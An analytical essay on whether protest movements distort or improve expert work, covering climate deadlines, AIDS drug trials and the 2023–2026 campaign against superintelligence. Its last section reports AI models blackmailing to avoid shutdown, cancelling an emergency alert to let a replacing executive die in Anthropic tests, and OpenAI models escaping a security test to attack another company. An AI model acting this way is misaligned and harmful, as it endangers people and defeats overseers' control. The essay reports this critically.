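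The year 2030 appears in two of the main findings. If warming continued at its current rate, it would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. In computer models that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. In those that kept it below 2°C, emissions fell by about 25 per cent by 2030.

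*The Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". That is a rough but defensible summary of the 45 per cent cut. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the member of Congress who sponsored the Green New Deal resolution, said that the world would end in twelve years if nobody addressed climate change. She had turned a conditional finding into a date for disaster, though she later said that nobody should have taken her literally. The IPCC had described harm that grows with each fraction of a degree, not a sudden catastrophe in 2030.

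Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace the twelve years to the earliest date in the range for reaching 1.5°C. They also describe how experts' earlier work on carbon budgets helped lead to the deadline. Peak warming depends almost directly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a fixed remaining budget, and dividing that budget by annual emissions gives the time left.

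The IPCC's own estimates give a looser deadline than a clock counting down in seconds suggests. At the start of 2018, the remaining carbon budget was about 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 580 billion for an even chance. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, which would use up those budgets in 10 years and nearly 14 years respectively. Uncertainty about how the climate responds could raise or lower the budget by 400 billion tonnes, or almost a decade of emissions.

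Asayama and colleagues feared that if the date passed without an obvious disaster, people might stop believing climate scientists. They also feared that governments under pressure to meet a deadline might use solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight to hold temperatures down without reducing emissions, and might neglect whether their policies were fair. Finally, they feared that the message would mostly reach people who were already worried and put off everyone else. These predictions are plausible, but the paper contains no measurements of any of them.

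An earlier deadline passed without much visible effect on trust. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) describes a 2017 *Nature* article in which prominent climate scientists and policy figures wrote that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or stayed level after 2020. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and then rose again. Far fewer people had heard of that deadline than of the twelve-year one, so it is a weak test of whether missed deadlines reduce trust. It does show that experts were setting deadlines before the school strikes began.

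Activists reply that a date gives people something to act on and that the 2030 milestone came from the IPCC. Asayama and colleagues partly agree, conceding that neither temperatures nor carbon budgets convey much urgency to non-experts. Thunberg also showed that a campaigner can include the caveats when she told the United Nations in September 2019 that halving emissions in ten years would give only a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. She had been less careful that April, when she told British politicians that an irreversible chain reaction would begin around 2030 unless emissions fell by at least half.

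Asayama and colleagues complained that most climate scientists had stayed silent about the deadline, and urged the IPCC to challenge it. Myles Allen of Oxford, a leading author of the 2018 report, had already challenged it himself. In April 2019, at the height of the London protests, he published an article asking protesters to stop saying that something terrible would happen to the whole planet in 2030. His public correction of his own side is good evidence that campaigning had not silenced the field, though only a few scientists did the same.

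Emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2018, so the 45 per cent cut is now practically unreachable. 2024 was also the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and scientists now expect the long-term average to pass that mark around 2030. The early end of the IPCC's range may therefore prove right, but it was only one end of a range when campaigners chose it, and reaching 1.5°C would not mean the end of the world.

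### Six billion deaths

Extinction Rebellion's claims about deaths had far less support. In August 2019 Roger Hallam, one of its founders, told the BBC that science predicted the deaths of six billion people this century. Scientists who checked the statement for the website Climate Feedback found nothing to support it.

The World Health Organization had estimated about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea. The estimate leaves out wars and the collapse of food supplies, so the true number could be much higher. But at that rate, 80 years would bring 20 million deaths, and Hallam's figure was 300 times as large.

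Scientists had said things that sounded similar. In 2009 Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a prominent German climate scientist, told a conference that a world 5°C warmer could support fewer than a billion people. In May 2019 *The Guardian* quoted his colleague Johan Rockström as doubting that a world 4°C warmer could support a billion. The newspaper later corrected the quotation because Rockström had said eight billion, or perhaps half of that. Both men were speaking about extreme warming, one in a talk and the other in an interview, but Hallam treated the deaths as what science predicted.

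That October, a BBC interviewer pressed Zion Lights, a spokeswoman for Extinction Rebellion, on the group's claims about billions of deaths, and she admitted that scientists disputed them. She left the group the following year and began campaigning for nuclear power.

### A false date for the Himalayan glaciers

Allen could correct the protesters because he knew what the IPCC had written. In 2007 the IPCC itself had published a false claim that came to it partly through a campaign group.

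The 2007 assessment gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. They could not plausibly melt that fast. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, the glaciologist Graham Cogley and colleagues calculated that the glaciers would have to shrink about 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999.

The 2035 date came from speculation by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who suggested it to journalists in 1999. *New Scientist* printed it, the conservation group WWF repeated the claim in a 2005 report, and the IPCC cited WWF. The IPCC added that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although the Himalayan glaciers covered only about 33,000. Those figures match a 1996 estimate for all glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the date as 2350.

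WWF passed on the mistake, but the IPCC's own procedures should have caught it. Its rules allowed authors to use reports that no journal had reviewed, provided they checked the quality. A reviewer noticed that glaciers could not disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, but the authors left the passage in. The *Mail on Sunday* quoted Murari Lal, who helped lead work on the chapter, as saying that the authors included the date to encourage politicians to act. Lal denied saying this. If the quotation were accurate, the episode would be much more damaging, because it would mean experts had chosen a claim for its effect.

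The IPCC at first responded poorly. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper questioning whether climate change was causing unusual glacier loss. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC withdrew the 2035 claim and expressed regret. The claim had never appeared in its summary for policymakers or in the volume on physical science, where glacier specialists had done most of their work.

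Pachauri and the UN secretary-general then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the assessments had been successful overall but needed stronger management. It wanted review editors to make sure authors answered reviewers' comments, and authors to label more clearly any sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence. The IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest, and told authors that newspapers and magazines were generally not valid sources.

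This is the clearest example so far of a campaign group's publication making experts' work worse. But no crowd had pressed the authors to include the date, and the error predates the mass climate protests by more than a decade. The same assessment also repeated an error from a Dutch government agency, stating that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lay below sea level when the correct figure was 26 per cent. The agency later checked the assessment's regional chapters and found no errors that undermined their main conclusions, though it thought the summaries concentrated on the worst effects.

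### Do climate scientists exaggerate or understate?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), the historian Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had more often underestimated change than overestimated it. If campaigning had generally pushed scientists towards alarm, their predictions should have erred in the other direction. Seas had risen faster than the IPCC projected in 2001, and Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than most models expected. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not understand it well enough.

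Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which make researchers more embarrassed by a false alarm than by a cautious estimate that turns out too low. Accusations of alarmism from opponents may have strengthened the habit. This seriously challenges the view that public controversy must make experts exaggerate, but Brysse and colleagues discussed only selected predictions, and ice is especially difficult to predict.

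Predictions of global temperature do not show a strong bias in either direction. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after they accounted for modellers sometimes misjudging future emissions, an error more about economics and policy than about the climate. Most of these projections predate the large protests, so they cannot show how the protests affected later work.

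More recent evidence is mixed. For years many researchers called a scenario with extremely high emissions "business as usual", even as the huge expansion of coal it assumed became less likely. That is a bad sign, especially as the most alarming studies of future damage often relied on this scenario. In January 2020, four months after the largest climate strikes in history, Hausfather and Glen Peters told their colleagues in *Nature* to stop calling it business as usual. The IPCC agreed in 2021 that such high emissions were unlikely. It also relied less on some of the newest climate models, because they projected faster warming than other evidence supported. Both changes made the outlook less frightening at a time when campaigners could have used the higher numbers.

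The scientist Patrick Brown has described pressure in the other direction. In 2023 he published a paper in *Nature* on how warming affects wildfires in California, then wrote that he had left out other causes, such as poor forest management, because leading journals preferred a simple story about climate change. He blamed editors and career incentives, not protesters. *Nature*'s editor replied that reviewers had asked about those other causes, and that Brown and his co-authors had argued for leaving them out.

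## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

AIDS activists of the 1980s and early 1990s are the best-known example of a mass movement that improved a technical field. AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys immune cells called CD4 cells until patients die of infections that healthy people would resist. Most of the early American patients were gay men. In March 1987, activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, which became famous for theatrical protests and its demand to get "drugs into bodies". In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Epstein (1996) traced how its members came to influence medical research. He interviewed both researchers and activists, but acknowledged "strong sympathies" with the activists.

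### How a trial worked in the mid-1980s

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company had to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe and effective. Researchers first gave it to a few people to find a tolerable dose, then gave it to a larger group to test whether it worked, and usually confirmed the result in a third, larger trial. The process often took six to eight years.

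To test whether a drug worked, researchers randomly assigned patients to the drug or to a control group, which in the early AIDS trials took a placebo, or dummy pill. Random assignment should make the two groups similar, so if one does better, the drug is the likely reason. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking the drug.

In the trial of AZT, the first drug approved against HIV, 145 patients received the drug and 137 received a placebo. By September 1986, 19 people on the placebo and one on AZT had died, so the monitors stopped the trial. The evidence was quick and convincing, but it depended on enough people in the control group dying. The rules also forbade patients to take other medicines, so that nothing else could explain the difference. Many later trials excluded people who had abnormal blood tests or had already tried another treatment.

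Patients often joined a drug trial because they had no other way to get the drug. According to Epstein, some in the AZT trial pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least a little AZT. Others in Miami opened the capsules and tasted them, since AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. When the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients reportedly took their pills to local chemists for analysis.

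Such behaviour makes an effective drug look weaker than it is. Suppose a drug would cut deaths during a trial from 20 to 10 per cent. If a third of the placebo group secretly take it, deaths in that group fall to about 17 per cent, and researchers need roughly twice as many patients to detect the difference. It is unclear how often this happened. Paul Volberding, who led a later AZT trial, said blood tests had found very little AZT in his placebo group. But those tests could not detect other drugs, and one man in the group told a gay newspaper he was secretly taking an unapproved one.

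### How the activists learned the science

Mark Harrington, who became a leader of ACT UP/New York's Treatment & Data Committee, had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts when he joined. He stayed up one night listing the scientific and bureaucratic words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist with 20 years' experience, taught recruits. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense.

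The activists made mistakes at first. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but that Harrington had since become a "very sophisticated important contributor" (Epstein, *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, 1995).

In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. They wanted access to drugs as soon as the first small trials had shown them to be safe, and permission for trial patients to take medicines that prevent infections. They also wanted trials to admit everyone the epidemic affected, and an end to double-blind trials with placebos. ACT UP/New York had prepared a 35-page handbook explaining the case to its members, and its media committee shortened it for reporters. When activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they argued for about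 five of their roughly forty demands.

### What the statisticians accepted

Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in June 1989. In most of the notes she wrote in the margins, she expressed dismay at what the activists had failed to understand, but she found many of their points sensible. She showed the agenda to colleagues and then invited activists to join the statisticians' regular meetings.

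The activists' best-supported objection concerned the rules for entering trials. Jim Eigo of ACT UP/New York described a site that had screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from a viral infection, could not enter a trial of a drug for the infection because he had already tried another drug for it. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, agreed that many such exclusions were unnecessary. Doctors would eventually prescribe a trial drug to people with abnormal blood tests, so researchers needed to know whether those people could tolerate it.

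Byar also saw no statistical reason to ban other medicines. If half the patients in a trial take something to prevent pneumonia, random assignment should split them about evenly between the groups, so the comparison remains fair. Volberding pointed out that a trial that admits very varied patients is less efficient, although its results apply to more people.

The statisticians rejected a blanket ban on placebos. Some critics had proposed comparing patients on a new drug with the records of earlier patients, but care was improving so quickly that the new patients might well live longer even if the drug did nothing. Byar insisted that a placebo was sometimes the fastest way to get an answer and therefore in patients' interest. By 1991 Eigo had come to accept placebos in short trials of important questions. The objection to placebos had been ACT UP's simplest and most moving complaint about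 trials but also one of its weakest, and its own specialists dropped it after arguing with people who knew more.

Few of the reforms were new; cancer researchers already used many of them. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP recalled that statisticians "had been trying to say a lot of these things for years". In October 1990, Byar and other statisticians called in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for broader entry rules and for patients to help plan trials. Byar said that colleagues had told him they already knew all this, but that there was plenty of evidence "they weren't using it". Anderson's argument that contention corrects elites fits this case fairly well, except that other experts had already worked out most of the correction.

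### A neglected drug, a parallel track and seats on committees

The campaign against pneumonia is the clearest case of activists producing evidence that the experts lacked. *Pneumocystis* pneumonia was the deadliest infection that followed HIV, and the inhaled drug pentamidine looked likely to prevent it. Government-funded researchers rated a trial a high priority in February 1987 but did not begin recruiting patients until June 1988. Meanwhile, activists asked Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS trials, to recommend the drug, but he refused because there was no data.

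A New York group of patients and doctors tested pentamidine themselves, and San Francisco doctors ran a separate trial comparing different doses, without a placebo. In 1989 the FDA approved the drug based on the results. It had never approved a drug solely on evidence from community research.

That summer Fauci endorsed the "parallel track", an idea developed by Eigo and other New York activists. Patients who could not join a trial would get a promising drug outside it while the trial continued. Researchers had feared that nobody would volunteer for a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that people who joined only out of desperation were the most likely to break the trial's rules. Fauci came to agree. Because the proposal came from the movement, his endorsement is good evidence of the movement's influence.

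Activists also wanted to help decide which drugs the government tested. In May 1990 about a thousand of them protested at the National Institutes of Health, and police arrested 82. Fauci later opened the trial network's committee meetings and gave patients' representatives a seat on every committee, though many researchers objected.

### Approval on a blood count

The hardest change to judge is faster approval. If researchers have to wait for deaths or serious illness, a trial can take years. Many activists therefore wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcomes patients care about. They favoured the CD4 count, which falls as HIV destroys the immune system. But a marker that predicts who will fall ill doesn't necessarily show whether a drug will help. Some drugs for irregular heartbeat had recently improved the accepted marker while tripling the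 risk of sudden death.

The FDA approved ddI in 1991, largely on CD4 counts, and a later trial supported the decision. In a study of 56 patients with no control group, CD4 counts rose sharply in people who took a similar drug, ddC, with AZT. Underground laboratories began making ddC, and by one estimate as many as 10,000 Americans were taking it by late 1991. The FDA approved the combination in June 1992 under a new policy of accelerated approval, on condition that further trials confirmed the benefit. A year later, results from the main trial showed that 39 per cent of patients on the combination had become seriously ill or died, compared with 42 per cent on AZT alone and 43 per cent on ddC alone. The differences could easily have been due to chance.

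Doubts also grew about AZT for people who had HIV but no symptoms. American researchers stopped Volberding's trial in 1989, after an average of 55 weeks, because AZT appeared to delay AIDS. A European trial called Concorde continued until 1993. Patients assigned to start AZT immediately had higher CD4 counts than those assigned to wait, but their three-year survival was 92 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for those assigned to wait. Nearly a third of the patients assigned to wait had started AZT early, which could have hidden a benefit. But a longer follow-up of Volberding's patients also found no gain in survival.

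Martin Hirsch, one of the American researchers, later said they would have been "strung up" if they had kept Volberding's trial going. He also thought the results had left them no choice, so it is hard to say whether fear of activists changed the decision. Activists shared responsibility for accelerated approval with drug companies, which stood to profit from it, and conservative campaigners for deregulation, who had wanted a weaker FDA for years. But activists supplied the moral case, and under the policy doctors were prescribing a combination before anyone knew whether it kept people alive.

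### The Treatment Action Group asks for larger trials

In early 1992 the core of the Treatment & Data Committee left ACT UP/New York and formed the Treatment Action Group (TAG). In Berlin in 1993, the researcher Margaret Fischl presented disappointing results for the drug ddC but emphasised one group of patients who seemed to have benefited. TAG's members publicly attacked her for this, even though they had hoped ddC would work. Their objection was sound, because anyone who divides patients in enough ways will find some group that did better by chance.

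In 1994 TAG went further and opposed early approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. It asked the FDA to require a much larger trial measuring illness and death. Project Inform and other groups were furious, because people who had run out of treatments might die while they waited. TAG's members replied that patients were already taking drugs that nobody knew how to use. They had changed their demand when the evidence changed, but only after leaving the mass organisation. Leicht doubts that movements can change their demands in this way.

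The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 without the trial TAG wanted. The drug was fairly weak in its original form, and the body absorbed it poorly. Another company tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in 1,090 very sick patients, who could keep taking their existing HIV drugs. After about seven months, 22 per cent of those on ritonavir had died or developed a new AIDS illness, compared with 38 per cent on a placebo. So TAG was right that a trial could measure deaths and illness without taking many years, at least for a strong drug in very sick people. Blood tests could also identify useful drugs, as TAG's opponents had argued, and by the end of the decade the FDA relied mainly on the amount of virus in patients' blood.

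### Why researchers listened

Researchers could not run trials without patients. By April 1987 the government's network had enrolled only 350 of the 1,000 people it had promised to enrol by the start of the year, partly because of its own delays. Activists could tell researchers which trials people would join and which rules they would break. They could also encourage or discourage volunteers, so researchers who ignored them risked getting no results.

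The activists' knowledge came largely from people who bore the risk, or from their friends and partners. But ACT UP's members were not representative of patients. In a survey of 413 members in New York, most did not have HIV, 80 per cent were men and 78 per cent were white. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, admitted to Epstein that she had represented activists, not people with AIDS. Patients facing death also had a strong reason to believe in a drug too soon, as the demand for bootleg ddC showed.

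Quick trial results limited the damage from such hopes. The first AZT trial took months, and the main ddC trial corrected a widespread belief within about three years. Activists and doctors were wrong for longest about early treatment with AZT, because its benefit or harm took years to appear.

A small group inside the movement did the technical work, and this also mattered. Epstein borrows the terms "lay expert" and "lay lay" to describe the gap that opened between these members and the rest. Some women in ACT UP/New York resented the specialists' easy access to officials and proposed a six-month halt to such meetings. They had good grounds for complaint, since the official definition of AIDS left out illnesses found only in women, and officials changed it partly because of their protests. Pressure from members who were not specialists therefore also improved the science.

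In 1990, members of ACT UP/San Francisco who wanted to concentrate on treatment left to form a separate chapter, ACT UP/Golden Gate. New leaders later took over ACT UP/San Francisco, and by the mid-1990s the chapter was telling people that HIV did not cause AIDS and that AIDS drugs were poison. The idea that HIV was harmless came from the Berkeley virologist Peter Duesberg, who had published it the month ACT UP was founded. Nearly all his colleagues rejected it, but the chapter kept promoting it even after new drug combinations had begun to cut deaths sharply. In 2000, Golden Gate renamed itself Survive AIDS to avoid being confused with the San Francisco chapter. Losing its treatment specialists may have made ACT UP/San Francisco easier to take over, but ACT UP/New York also lost many of its own and never denied that HIV causes AIDS.

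## The public campaign to stop superintelligence, 2023–2026

Drug trials corrected some of the AIDS activists' mistakes within a few years, but no trial can test in advance whether superintelligence would cause human extinction. Anyone judging the campaigners' public claims therefore has to compare them with the arguments, surveys and experiments those claims came from.

### From open letters to marches

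The campaign began among experts. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July, and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

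In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement made no specific demand, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI that spring to campaign for a pause without the six-month limit. Stop AI, founded in San Francisco in 2024, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. A month later FLI published a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.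 More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist.

The first letter tied its pause to GPT-4, and that demand soon went out of date, as Leicht would expect. FLI then replaced it with a demand that named no model, and collected more signatures than before. This counts a little against his view that movements cannot change their demands, although people who sign a letter are less attached to its demand than movement members who have marched for one.

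Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that the London march of 28 February 2026 had 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. PauseAI (2026) claimed "more than 300" in its press release. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands", which no other count supports.

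Even the figure of 300 overstates the support for a pause, because the two groups brought roughly equal numbers and Pull the Plug campaigns mainly about present harms. Many marchers told Transformer they were worried about data centres or about AI companies copying artists' work. One illustrator had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything."

Sloan put that July's San Francisco crowd in the "low hundreds". The best-attended march was probably PauseAI's in London on 21 November, but reports of its size differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of people. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* gave about a thousand without saying who had counted. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gave around 1,000, alongside PauseAI's description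 of the rally as its largest, so the figure may be the organisers' own. Two weeks later, hundreds joined another London march, organised by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug.

The campaign against superintelligence has reached far more people through books, videos and news reports than through marches, so its public claims matter more than the size of its crowds. The nuclear freeze movement, by comparison, drew nearly a million people to its rally in New York.

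### The book and the longer technical case

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition. In the text, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to a superintelligence built with something like today's techniques and understanding of AI. They do not think building one safely will always be impossible.

Engineers build a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody understands the result in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that a trained system may end up with goals its makers never intended. They argue that a superintelligence with even slightly strange goals could pursue them further by taking the resources that people need to live. If it succeeded, in their view, its makers would have no second chance.

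Much of the support for the claim that AI could develop strange goals comes from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Training might likewise give an AI preferences that match its makers' wishes only while its options are limited.

Yudkowsky had published a longer and more technical case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay with more than 40 numbered points. One was that an AI's abilities would probably grow fast, and that many safeguards that had worked on weaker systems might then fail at the same time. The book contains much less argument for this premise.

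Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made that gap a central objection in her review, *More Was Possible* (2025). If abilities grow gradually, engineers can study a long series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last, and learn from mistakes that are not yet fatal. The claim that people get only one try therefore requires some reason to think the dangerous system will be very different from all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's older reason was an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself. Collier thought the book still depended on something like this without arguing for it properly.

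Defenders of the book replied that its argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in abilities. Even if progress is slow, they argued, some system will eventually be the first that can overpower humanity, and tests on weaker systems cannot fully settle how it will behave. This is a good argument that some risk will remain, but a much weaker one for near-certain death, which also requires the lessons from weaker systems to be of little use.

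The philosopher Will MacAskill, who also takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, was disappointed by the book for related reasons. In a short online review, he objected to the analogy with evolution because AI developers can choose what a system learns from, test it and change course, which evolution could not. He also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophe, since a system's goals might differ somewhat from its makers' without leading it to kill everyone.

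The argument therefore lost some of its support in the version written for a general audience. Yudkowsky and Soares answered many objections in a long online supplement, but the book alone makes a weaker inference than the 2022 essay did. Yudkowsky was already predicting almost certain disaster in that essay, so the book's confidence did not come from popularisation. Critics who find this certainty unjustified in the book generally say the same of the longer version.

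Collier and MacAskill published their criticism in September 2025, when the book had just come out and its supporters were trying to make it a bestseller. Both belong to circles that supply many of AI safety's researchers and donors. At least in this case, people who shared the campaign's general worry felt free to criticize its most prominent statement when doing so was least convenient for the campaign.

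### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin popularised the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. Campaigners and journalists repeated it widely.

The number came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small research group in California. The group contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. Different people received different questions, so only 162 answered the one about losing control of AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, so "half of AI researchers" referred to about 81 people.

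Another 149 people were asked a broader question, how likely future AI advances of any kind were to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The broader probability should be at least as high as the narrower one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that the estimates depended heavily on wording or on who happened to get each question.

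Both questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which the popular version leaves out. A future in which machines ruled over billions of living people would count under either survey question but would not be extinction.

A much larger survey followed in late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), based on 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Across three versions of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The 51 per cent figure came from the version about losing control, which roughly 660 people answered.

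The claim held up fairly well in a larger sample, but only with the question wording that produced the highest answers, and only if the missing reference to disempowerment is added. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and they were experts in building AI, who may have no special skill at forecasting its effects on civilisation. A majority also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, which is compatible with a 10 per cent chance of disaster but would give the public a very different impression.

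PauseAI used a stronger version in its February 2026 press release. It quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. The surveys do not support this. In the 2023 survey, about half the respondents or more gave estimates below 10 per cent on two of the three questions, and on the third they divided almost evenly. However, Russell's statement assumes that superintelligence arrives, and the surveys did not, so the same researchers might have given higher estimates under his assumption.

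In the same press release, PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, described a scientific consensus that superintelligent systems "could have catastrophic consequences". That claim is easier to defend because "could" covers small probabilities, but it does not distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 50 per cent one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Both statements can be true, since researchers can think a disaster is possible some day without thinking anyone has shown it to be close.

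### Ten per cent in ten years, or in four

In September 2026 the campaign gained a newer risk estimate, again from insiders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade ends. The post received 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

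Hubinger considered the current risk low and was describing a future without proper safeguards, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

Journalists soon combined the two men's statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and shortened the period from ten years to about four. Foot also wrote of a 10 per cent chance by the end of the decade. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years, less than half of it would fall before 2030, and the share would be even smaller if later, stronger models are more dangerous.

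That month, PauseAI supporters protested outside Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) called the number a warning from "scientists" in its headline, although it was one researcher's estimate. A few days later, a Pull the Plug activist interrupted a London technology event. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*, she kept the ten-year period, but she too gave the figure without saying whose it was. In these examples, campaigners distorted the date less than reporters did.

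Miller told Foot that 10 per cent was "somewhat optimistic" if development continued, but that he did not expect extinction, because he thought people would recognise the danger and stop. This argument for a pause doesn't require doom to be certain, but it is harder to fit on a placard than a single percentage.

Coxon added that senior people tone down their language in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, some experts' public statements are milder than their beliefs, which resembles the restraint that Brysse and colleagues described among climate scientists. But a fear is not better supported because someone holds it privately. Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and millions of people repeating it would not add evidence for it.

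Coxon had pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Other specialists drew a narrower lesson from the same events. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security practice might be the most achievable first step. He declined to predict the future and accepted that alignment looked harder than his own work.

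According to Foot, tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI in a matter of days after the warnings. An expert made the alarming claim before the movement used it to recruit people, which matters for the question of who influences whom.

### Paying for an audience

ControlAI, the British campaign group that sponsored an episode of SciShow, turned to other people's YouTube channels because few people watched its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's videos on its own channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million. ControlAI's collaborations have had titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

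That title is a poor summary of any argument in the field. A viewer might help a little by contacting a politician, but no one can avert a global catastrophe in 17 seconds. The wording also resembles a diet advertisement, though it may still lead people to a careful video. The newspaper noted that videos backed by safety groups don't always include the most extreme forecasts, and that some explain how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have misbehaved.

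Hank Green, who worked with ControlAI on the SciShow episode he hosted, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". FLI has also funded 30 media projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. Donors can evidently buy access to a large audience even if the presenter doesn't share their conclusion.

The clearest example of a title becoming more alarming came from Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety. He made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

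The detail presumably came from a second test in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave models control of emergency alerts at a fictional company, then told them that an executive who planned to replace them was trapped in a server room and would die without help. Many of the models cancelled the alert. The researchers called the setup extremely contrived and stressed that they had seen nothing like it in real use. So the new title had a basis in the research, but Spartz had moved the more artificial of the two results into the title, where the most people would see it.

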